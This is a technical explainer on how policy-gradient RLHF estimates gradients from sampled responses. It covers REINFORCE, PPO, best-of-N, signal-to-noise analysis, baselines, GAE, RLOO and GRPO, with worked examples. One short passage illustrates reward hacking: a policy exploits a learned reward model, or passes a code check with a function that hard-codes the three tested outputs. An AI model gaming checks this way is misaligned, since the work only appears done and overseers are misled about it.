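# Sample-based estimation and exploration in policy-gradient RLHF for language models

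## How RLHF learns from a model's own responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The language model then writes answers of its own, the second model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to 2017 experiments in which people judged clips of software agents playing Atari games. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe for language models in 2022, and ChatGPT made RLHF famous later that year.

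In the last stage of that recipe, the model learns from its own responses, but it can generate only a tiny sample of the possible ones. Most of the method's practical difficulties result from this.

### Tokens, responses and the policy

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. The user's text is the prompt, $x$, and the complete generated text is the response, $y$, which many papers call a completion or a rollout.

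Multiplying the token probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. A model that only predicts the next token also defines a probability distribution over complete responses, which is called the policy in reinforcement learning. The probability of a complete response is small even when the text is predictable. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the response has a probability of about 1 in 38,000.

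In classical reinforcement learning, an agent acts many times, and each action changes the situation it faces next. RLHF usually leaves out most of this structure. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the common simplification, in which the prompt is the situation, the entire response is one action that receives one reward, and the next prompt is unrelated to the last.

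### Three stages of training

A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model on prompts paired with good written answers. Each training step raises the probability of the answer's tokens. According to Lambert, InstructGPT needed roughly 10,000 such examples.

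Written answers are expensive, though, and qualities like tone or harmlessness seldom have one correct text to imitate. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better, as Liu and colleagues point out. Their running example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of human judgements on model output. The prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the reader should check a recent source, and the annotator prefers the second answer.

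The second stage turns many such comparisons into a reward model, which gives any prompt and response a numerical score $r(x, y)$. It is usually a language model whose last layer has made way for a small one that outputs a single number. Training rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which ties the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ to the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

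A gap of 1 between two responses' scores means that people should prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training picks the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding 5 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on comparisons of responses to 33,000 prompts.

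Reinforcement learning, the third stage, starts from the fine-tuned model and a set of prompts without written answers (31,000 prompts for InstructGPT). The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the scores determine which responses become more likely. Low scores also provide a training signal by making responses less likely, and imitation has no equivalent signal. No person reads these responses during training, because the reward model replaces the annotators, even on kinds of text they never compared.

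### Learned and verifiable rewards

Some tasks need no reward model because a program can check the response. If the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, code can extract the final answer and check whether it equals 77. If the prompt asks for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, a program can run the function on inputs with known outputs. Rewards computed this way are called verifiable rewards. They are typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, though some setups give partial credit for passing some of the tests.

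*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks verifiable wherever possible. A checking program takes very little compute and gives the same response the same score every time. A learned reward model is an approximation, and the policy can learn to exploit its errors. The guide also acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be verified, so learned rewards are still used.

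An exact check can still reward a response that doesn't do what the check's designer wanted. For example, the three tests that Lambert gives for the Fibonacci function check its values at 0, 1 and 10, so a function that simply returned 0, 1 and 55 for those inputs would pass all three and earn full reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a paper on tasks without exact checks, therefore goes a bit far when it describes verifiable rewards as "not directly manipulable by the policy".

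Sampling works the same way with pass-or-fail rewards and reward models, but results from one setting may not hold in the other. A pass-or-fail reward doesn't show which of two wrong answers was closer, while a reward model ranks all answers, sometimes wrongly. Training for mathematics and code also often omits the penalty that keeps an RLHF policy near its starting point.

### The objective, and why nobody can compute it

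That penalty exists because a policy that chases a learned score alone tends to go wrong. It can drift into text where the reward model's scores are too generous. Lambert lists typical symptoms, among them repeated text, sudden switches of language and a profusion of special characters. RLHF therefore maximises expected reward minus a charge for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model:

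$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average weighted by probability. The second term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

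$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the trained policy and the reference policy agree. It becomes large when the trained policy puts a lot of probability on responses that the reference policy hardly ever produces. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

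If the policy could be any distribution at all, the best one would have a simple formula, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by a factor that grows with the response's reward, then normalizes. With $\beta = 0.1$, scoring one point above another response increases the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is 2.7. The normalizing constant $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities add up to one, is hard to compute because it requires summing a term for every possible response.

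The expected reward has the same problem. Written out, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, the sum has $50{,}000^{100}$ terms, which is about $10^{470}$. A machine scoring a billion responses every second since the Big Bang would have scored fewer than $10^{27}$ by now. A 100-token response is only one paragraph long, and models that reason at length before answering can need 10,000 to 100,000 tokens or more on a hard problem.

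Nearly all of those $10^{470}$ strings are gibberish with negligible probability, but skipping them would still leave far too many responses to sum over. If only two tokens were plausible at each position, 100 positions would give about $10^{30}$ responses. If each token depended only on the one before it, and the reward were a sum of small local pieces, a computer could calculate the sum one position at a time without listing the responses. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) studies simplified models of roughly this kind. This shortcut doesn't work in a real system, because each token depends on everything before it and the reward model assigns one number to the whole response.

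Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, accordingly call the full sum intractable and turn to sampling. The policy writes responses $y_1, \dots, y_B$ to prompts $x_1, \dots, x_B$, and the average of their rewards stands in for the expectation:

$$\hat{J} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} r(x_i, y_i)$$

This works because the policy produces responses in proportion to their probability, so the sample average needs no explicit weights. The same responses also yield an estimate of the KL penalty. Suppose a sampled response has a log-probability of −100 under the policy and −110 under the reference policy. It contributes 10 to the average, and with $\beta = 0.05$ the penalty lowers its reward by 0.5. Training also requires the gradient of the objective, which gives the direction in which to move the parameters, and this too must be estimated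 from the sample.

### One iteration of PPO

InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this stage. PPO is older than RLHF for language models and became the standard method for it. It is a policy-gradient method, which means it directly adjusts the policy in the estimated direction of higher reward. A PPO run repeats one loop, typically hundreds of times according to *OPPO* (2025), a paper on speeding up the loop.

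The loop begins by sampling responses from the policy for a batch of prompts. The software stores the probability the policy assigned to each token when generating it. Sampling is the slow part of the loop when responses are long.

The next step is scoring, which uses three other models. The reward model gives each response a score. The reference model supplies the token probabilities used in the KL penalty. The value model predicts, at every token, how much reward is still to come. PPO implementations usually assign the reward model's score to the last token and subtract the KL penalty at each token. A reward model can give erratic scores to responses cut off by the length limit, so Lambert advises scoring only finished responses and giving the others a fixed penalty.

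PPO uses these numbers to compute advantages, which measure how much better or worse the outcome was than the value model predicted. If the prediction was 0.4 and the response received a reward of 0.9, the advantage is roughly +0.5 and the response should become more likely. A response that received 0.1 against the same prediction should become less likely.

The update adjusts the policy according to the advantages, and PPO limits how far a single batch can shift it. The update also moves the value model's predictions towards the observed rewards. Training commonly uses each batch for one to four such steps.

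After that, PPO discards the batch. The policy has changed, and the stored responses came from an earlier version of it, so PPO has to generate new ones for the next iteration. Some other reinforcement learning algorithms instead keep old experience in a buffer and reuse it for a long time.

| Model | During training | Job in each iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (or actor) | Changes | Writes the responses, then learns from them |
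| Reference model | Frozen | Gives the token probabilities for the KL penalty |
| Reward model | Frozen | Gives each finished response a score |
| Value model (or critic) | Changes | Predicts the reward still to come at each token |

All four models can be large. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts their memory requirement at close to four times that of the policy alone, though this is a rule of thumb because setups vary. *HetRL* (2025) notes that the reward and value models can differ in size from the policy, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the value model is only a small extra output attached to the policy.

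### Best-of-N sampling

A reward model can also improve answers with no reinforcement learning at all. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes $N$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score:

$$y_{\text{best}} = \underset{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_N\}}{\arg\max}\; r(x, y)$$

The model's parameters stay as they were. The price is that every answer costs $N$ generations for as long as the system is in use, whereas PPO pays during training and afterwards answers with a single draw. (A close relative, rejection sampling, fine-tunes the model on the winning responses and so makes some of the gain permanent.)

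Researchers often use best-of-N as a baseline for RLHF. The comparison is fair because both are ways to get a high score while staying near the original model. PPO stays near it through the KL penalty, while best-of-N does so by drawing every candidate from the original model. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-N asymptotically optimises the same KL-penalised objective.

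Best-of-N also shows the limits of sampling. If the model writes an excellent response to some prompt once in 10,000 attempts, 16 samples will include one about 0.16% of the time. The rest of the time, best-of-N returns a weaker response, however highly the reward model would have scored an excellent one. PPO has the same limit at each iteration, but its samples also determine what the policy will tend to write next.

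Learning from sampled responses raises three questions. The first is how far an average over a few hundred responses can be from the true expectation, and how much that error matters over hundreds of small updates. The second is how much computation it takes to generate new responses after every handful of updates, and whether the old ones could safely be used for longer. The third and hardest concerns responses the policy never samples, because training only on its own responses provides no direct evidence that these others exist.

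## Estimating the gradient from samples

Every RLHF update needs the gradient of the expected reward, which gives, for each model parameter, how much the expected reward would change if that parameter rose slightly. Averaging sampled rewards does not give this gradient, because each reward is just a number and doesn't show how the parameters influenced which response was sampled. The standard solution is to rewrite the gradient as an average over responses and estimate that average from samples.

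### The REINFORCE derivation

For one prompt $x$, the expected reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$. The reward of a given text does not depend on the policy's parameters, so only the probabilities contribute to the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Sampling cannot estimate this sum yet, because its terms carry no probabilities as weights. The chain rule supplies them. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, each $\nabla \pi$ equals $\pi \nabla \log \pi$, and therefore

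$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The policy writes $N$ responses, and their average estimates the gradient:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x,y_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Statisticians call $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the score function, a term unrelated to the scores a reward model gives. It is the direction in parameter space that makes response $y$ more likely. A response's probability is a product over tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the score function has one term per token. Supervised fine-tuning computes the same terms, so a policy-gradient step looks much like fine-tuning on the model's own responses, with each response weighted by its reward.

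Ronald Williams introduced this estimator in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. If the responses are sampled from the current policy, the estimator is unbiased, meaning that the expected value of each sampled term is the true gradient. The average over many independent batches therefore converges to the true gradient. PPO accepts some bias in exchange for robustness, but *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that PPO reduces to REINFORCE when every update uses fresh samples.

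The score function averages to zero, because the probabilities always sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over responses sampled from the policy, so adding a constant to every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The KL penalty on a response, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, depends on the parameters, but differentiating it only adds a multiple of this zero average. The software can therefore subtract the penalty from the reward and treat the result as a fixed number when computing the gradient.

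### Average reward, gradient and best response

A sample large enough to estimate the average reward may be far too small to estimate its gradient, and useless for finding the best response.

The average reward is easy to estimate from samples. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the standard error of an average over $N$ independent responses is at most $1/(2\sqrt{N})$. A thousand responses give an error of at most 0.016, and four thousand halve that limit. This limit doesn't depend on the number of possible responses, even when there are $10^{470}$ of them, just as a poll of a thousand people works about as well for a country as for a city. Reward-model scores have no fixed bounds, but the standard error is still their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{N}$, and the estimate works as well provided that no extremely rare response has an enormous score.

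As in best-of-N sampling, a policy that generates the best response with probability $p$ needs $1/p$ samples on average to find it. Suppose almost every response to a prompt earns a reward of 0.5 and one in a million earns 1. A thousand samples would give an almost perfect estimate of the average reward, but 99.9% of the time they would include none of the better responses. The size of the output space can matter because a policy that spreads its probability over more texts has less left for any one of them.

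The gradient is harder to estimate than the average reward because its error matters relative to its size. A chart of training progress is still readable if the average reward is off by 0.02. But if the true gradient has length 0.01 and the estimate is off by 0.02, the update is mostly noise.

### When correct responses are rare

The simplest useful example has two possible responses. The correct one has probability $p$ and reward 1, and the other has reward 0. A single parameter $\theta$ determines the probability through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The score function of the correct response is then $1-p$, and the true gradient of the expected reward is $p(1-p)$.

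An estimate from one sample equals $1-p$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise. Its variance is $p(1-p)^3$. Dividing by the squared mean gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{g})}{(\mathbb{E}\,\hat{g})^2} = \frac{p(1-p)^3}{p^2(1-p)^2} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

| Probability of the correct response | True gradient | Variance of one sample | Variance ÷ squared mean | Chance that 16 samples contain no correct response |
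|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 1 | 0.002% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.073 | 9 | 19% |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0097 | 99 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 999 | 98% |

At $p = 0.01$, 16 samples usually give an estimate of exactly zero. If one of the 16 is correct, the estimate is 6.25 times the true gradient, and if two are correct, 12.5 times. The estimator is unbiased, so these outcomes average to the true gradient, but no single batch of 16 can give an estimate close to it. The same 16 responses estimate the average reward with a typical error of 0.025, which is good enough for many purposes.

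Raw variance is a misleading measure of this problem. In the table, the variance falls once the success rate drops below 0.1, because the estimate is nearly always zero. But the squared gradient falls faster, so the ratio of variance to squared gradient keeps growing. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) derives a similar pattern for estimators that subtract a baseline from the reward. For each prompt, the variance of these estimators is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate, so it peaks at $p = 1/2$. The derivation assumes that a response's reward is uncorrelated with the size of its gradient.

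Researchers therefore compare the noise with the signal. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of a gradient estimate is

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}\,\hat{g}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{g} - \mathbb{E}\,\hat{g}\|^2}$$

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the squared length of the true gradient divided by the variance of the gradient estimate, summed over all parameters. In the two-response example, the SNR is $p/(1-p)$ for one sample and $N$ times that for $N$ samples. At $p = 0.01$, 16 samples give an SNR of about 0.16, and an SNR of 1 takes 99 samples.

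The SNR bears directly on progress. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED-RL*, use a standard result from optimisation: if the gradient does not change too abruptly, one update of unit step size raises the expected reward on average by at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\nabla J\|^2 \left(1 - \frac{1}{\mathrm{SNR}}\right)$$

Below an SNR of 1, this argument guarantees no improvement unless the step is made smaller. The best step size gives a guaranteed gain of $\tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla J\|^2 \cdot \mathrm{SNR}/(1+\mathrm{SNR})$. At an SNR of 0.16, that is about 14% of the gain guaranteed with the exact gradient, so noisy gradients can still train a model, but slowly.

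Success rates this low are common in training on mathematics, where a program checks the answer. Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 problems from a public training set and sampled 50 responses to each. A model with 1.5 billion parameters failed all 50 times on about 34% of the problems, and one with 7 billion did so on 25.8%. They have since noted on the preprint that they are investigating an issue and that results may change. Failing 50 times does not prove that a model cannot solve a problem, because a model that succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$ on each response will still fail all 50 times in 61% of cases.

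A learned reward model rarely gives a response exactly zero, which can make the gradient estimate noisier. Suppose the two responses in the example score 6 and 5 instead of 1 and 0. The true gradient stays the same, but at $p = 0.01$ the ratio of variance to squared mean rises from 99 to about 3,600. The noise in plain REINFORCE would therefore depend on the reward model's zero point, which is arbitrary. Subtracting a baseline removes this problem, and practically every RLHF system does so.

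### Why long responses add noise

Real responses consist of hundreds or thousands of token choices. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) identify two ways this makes the gradient estimate noisier. The first is that noise accumulates across tokens. Each token adds a term to the score function that averages to zero given the preceding text. The sum behaves like a random walk, so its variance grows with every step and its typical magnitude grows like the square root of the number of tokens.

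The second is that one reward, known only at the end, multiplies the whole sum. If a response fails because of a sign error in one line, the update treats every other token as if it had contributed to the mistake. These wrong attributions cancel over many responses but remain in a single batch.

Extending the two-response example shows both effects together. Suppose a response consists of $T$ independent choices between two equally likely tokens, each choice with its own parameter. The reward is 1 if the first choice is right and 0 otherwise, so the other choices have no influence. The true gradient is zero for all parameters except the first, but in the estimate every correct response pushes all $T$ parameters up or down. The ratio of variance to squared mean is $2T - 1$, which is 1 for a single choice and 199 for a hundred. The ratio is even higher when success is rare. If the first choice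 is right only 1% of the time, adding 99 irrelevant choices raises the ratio from 99 to about 2,600.

In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) prove a general version for agents that act over many turns. They call the fraction of turns that can affect the outcome the decision density, $\rho$. When one number weights the entire sequence, the other turns add no signal but add variance in proportion to their number. An ideal method that judged each turn separately would give those turns zero weight. Its advantage over the single weight, measured as the square root of the SNR defined above, grows like $1/\sqrt{\rho}$.

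Their experiment used a small transformer in an artificial maze of doors, where they could set the density of real decisions. With 50 irrelevant turns for every real decision, the turn-by-turn estimator had 17.4 times the signal-to-noise ratio of the whole-sequence one, or about 300 times on the squared scale. With no irrelevant turns, it still had 2.3 times as much. The effect on training was much smaller. The whole-sequence method needed about 2.1 times as many steps with 50 irrelevant turns per decision, and practically the same number with none. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the signal-to-noise measurements used exact values at the start of training, while the training runs used values estimated from extra samples. Still, they suggest that a large loss in gradient quality can slow training only modestly. Nobody has measured the decision density of real language-model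 tasks in this way.

Length also overstates the noise when much of the text is predictable. Li and colleagues approximate a token's contribution by the squared length of the gradient at the model's output layer:

$$\hat{w}_t = 1 - 2\,\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. If the policy was almost certain of the token it wrote, this is close to zero. If it chose between two equally likely tokens, it is 0.5. In their mathematics runs, responses of the same length differed widely in total gradient size, and among responses to one prompt, longer ones sometimes had smaller gradients. So the noise depends on how many uncertain choices a response contains, and token count is a crude proxy for that.

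### Tokens or whole responses as actions

These results are relevant to an old disagreement about what counts as an action in RLHF. In the token-level view, each token is an action chosen given the text so far, so a response is a long sequence of decisions. The response-level view, the usual simplification in RLHF, treats the complete response as a single action. This makes RLHF a bandit problem, meaning a reinforcement learning problem with only one decision.

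*Back to Basics* (2024) argues for the response-level view in RLHF with learned rewards. Appending a token to a text has a completely predictable result, unlike an action in a game or a robot's environment. The reward model also scores only the finished text, so the only reward at every earlier token is the KL term. The paper concludes that modelling unfinished responses is unnecessary. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) objects that treating a response as a single action ignores that language models generate text one token at a time, and it proposes rewards for individual tokens. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also notes that one reward per response gives sparse feedback. It describes a method that spreads the reward over the tokens according to the reward model's attention weights, which indicate how much each token influenced the score.

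Plain REINFORCE gives the same gradient estimate whether it treats the whole response or each token as an action. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so weighting the whole response by its reward is the same as weighting each token by that reward. The two views lead to different calculations only when an algorithm gives different tokens different weights, which requires information about unfinished responses.

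A token cannot affect rewards that came before it, so an algorithm can weight each token by only the rewards that follow it, known as the reward-to-go. This reduces noise in the gradient estimate without adding bias. In RLHF, it removes the KL penalties on earlier tokens from a token's weight. The reward model's score remains in every token's weight because it arrives after the last token.

The rest has to come from token-level rewards or from a value model like PPO's. A perfect value model would give irrelevant tokens zero weight, but a real one makes errors that bring back some of the noise it was meant to remove. In Pernot and Retault's analysis, the benefit of turn-by-turn weighting is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\rho + \sigma^2}$, where $\rho$ is the decision density and $\sigma^2$ is the noise from the value model's errors. Once that noise exceeds the decision density, the benefit stops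 growing however many irrelevant turns there are. The formula covers only errors that average out, and systematic errors can point the update in the wrong direction. The token-level view therefore helps when few tokens matter and the value model can identify them, but the second condition is doubtful in ordinary RLHF.

### Measuring gradient noise in practice

To measure the noise, researchers freeze the policy, compute the gradient on several separate batches, and see how much the results differ. With $B$ batch gradients $g_1, \dots, g_B$ and their average $\bar{g}$, the estimated variance is

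$$\widehat{V} = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \|g_b - \bar{g}\|^2$$

Dividing $\|\bar{g}\|^2$ by $\widehat{V}$ gives an estimate of the SNR. This ratio can also be used to compare algorithms whose gradients differ in scale, because rescaling a gradient multiplies signal and noise power equally. GRPO, a method without a value model, divides its advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the scale of the gradient, so *SocialRL* (2026) compares it with PPO by SNR. Papers variously report this ratio, its square root or its inverse, so published figures may not be directly comparable.

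*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* measured gradient noise in one test with a small model on school mathematics. The researchers fixed a batch of 64 prompts, generated a large pool of responses and computed 64 gradients from random subsets of the pool. Noise relative to signal fell as the number of responses per prompt rose, for all three algorithms they compared. Fixing the prompts isolates the noise from sampling responses, but an actual training run also has noise from the choice of prompts, which can be large. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) compared batches of equal total size and found that eight responses to each prompt consistently gave a noisier gradient than one response to each of eight times as many prompts.

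Measurements from only a few gradients tend to overstate the signal, because the average $\bar{g}$ still contains noise. Its squared length exceeds the true signal by $V/B$ on average, where $V$ is the true variance of a batch gradient. In the two-response example with $p = 0.01$ and 16 samples per batch, using four batches would make the signal look about two and a half times its true size. Subtracting $\widehat{V}/B$ corrects this on average, though the result can be erratic. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, avoid sampling by studying control problems simple enough for exact calculation, and warn that estimates from a modest number of trials can misrepresent how training behaves. In their examples, the noise-to-signal ratio typically rises as the policy approaches an optimum. If language models behave similarly, a measurement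 at the start of a run could look much better than later ones.

Computing dozens of gradients for a large model takes too much compute to repeat throughout training. Li and colleagues instead monitor each batch with the output-layer approximation above. They sum $\hat{w}_t$ over a response's tokens, multiply by the squared advantage, and average over the batch to approximate the total power of the individual gradients. They then subtract the squared length of the batch's average gradient, which the update already computes, to estimate the noise. The approximation is only proportional to the true gradient size, and even that requires gradients to spread evenly through the network. It is therefore better suited to detecting a sudden rise in noise during a run than to measuring the SNR.

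## Baselines and how much noise reduction is needed

A policy-gradient update weights each response's score function by its reward. Subtracting a baseline from the reward can remove most of the noise in the gradient estimate without biasing it, as long as the baseline does not depend on the response. The difference is called the advantage. Researchers agree on this but disagree about how elaborate the baseline should be and whether a less noisy gradient is worth some bias.

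### Why a baseline adds no bias

Let $b(x)$ be any number that may vary with the prompt but not with the response. The expected gradient estimate is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta J - b(x)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta J$$

Subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the gradient if the baseline is the same for every response the policy might have written, because it then factors out of the expectation and the remaining score function averages to zero. The same argument applies to each token, so a token's baseline can depend on all the text before it. It can also depend on other responses to the same prompt, since the policy samples them independently. But it must not depend on the response's own reward. In the extreme case, a baseline equal to that reward would make every advantage,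 and therefore the gradient, zero.

Suppose a policy chooses between two equally likely responses with rewards 11 and 10, and one parameter controls the choice, as in the earlier two-response example. The score function is $+0.5$ for the better response and $-0.5$ for the other. Without a baseline, the estimate from one sample is either $5.5$ or $-5$. These average to the true gradient of 0.25, but half of the updates go in the wrong direction. The variance is 27.6, or 441 times the squared gradient. With a baseline of 10.5, the advantages are $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, and the estimate is 0.25 for either response, so the variance is zero.

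Baselines rarely work this well. Suppose a prompt has 100 equally likely responses, only one is correct, and each response $i$ has its own parameter $\theta_i$ and probability proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. The best constant baseline is the average reward, 0.01, and it reduces the ratio of variance to squared gradient only from 99 to 98. A baseline removes noise from the general level of the rewards but provides no information about a correct response that the policy hasn't sampled.

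The average reward is not always the best choice. Writing $s$ for the score function, the constant that minimizes the variance for a prompt is

$$b^*(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\|s\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]}$$

The baseline that minimizes variance is an average reward that gives more weight to responses with large gradients. It equals the ordinary average if rewards are uncorrelated with squared gradient length, which most methods implicitly assume.

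### PPO's critic and generalized advantage estimation

PPO uses the predictions of its value model, or critic, as a baseline that changes within a response. If an early mistake makes failure almost certain, a good critic's prediction drops at that point, so later tokens are penalized little for the failure.

The critic can also stand in for part of the reward, which is known as bootstrapping. Let $V(s_t)$ be its prediction before token $t$ and $r_t$ any reward that arrives with the token. The change in outlook across that token is

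$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

with $V = 0$ after the last token. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up these changes with weights that shrink with distance:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The general formula also discounts later rewards, but RLHF usually doesn't. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the actual remaining reward minus $V(s_t)$. At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage includes only the change across the token itself.

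Suppose a three-token response earns a reward of 1 at the end, and the critic predicted 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 before the three tokens. Ignoring the KL penalty, the advantages are:

| $\lambda$ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With $\lambda = 0$, most of the credit goes to the second token, which is right if that token made success likely. But if the true chance of success stayed at 0.5, the token contributed nothing and the update reinforces an irrelevant choice. Larger batches don't remove this error, because the critic's prediction is wrong in the same way in every batch. With $\lambda = 1$, the same wrong prediction only makes the baseline worse, which adds noise but no bias. Lowering $\lambda$ therefore usually reduces variance and increases bias.

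With a fixed $\lambda$, advantage estimates depend more on the critic as responses get longer. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the outcome has a weight of only 0.6% for a token 100 positions before the end. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by setting $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha H)$ for a response of $H$ tokens. The outcome then keeps a weight of at least about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ in long responses, which is 14% for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 51% for $\alpha = 1.5$.

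A critic also takes up memory. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes critic-free methods as the default for language models, although critics dominate elsewhere in reinforcement learning.

### RLOO and GRPO

These methods sample a group of $G$ responses to each prompt and use the group's rewards as the baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each response with the average of the others:

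$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and made popular with its R1 model in 2025, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation. For four responses with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 1, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.433.

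| Method | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of the wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1/3 | −1 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| GRPO | 0.58 | −1.73 |

The group average includes the response's own reward, which breaks the independence rule but does little harm before the division. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* that this multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$. With four responses, the average update is three quarters as long and points in the same direction, so a higher learning rate compensates exactly.

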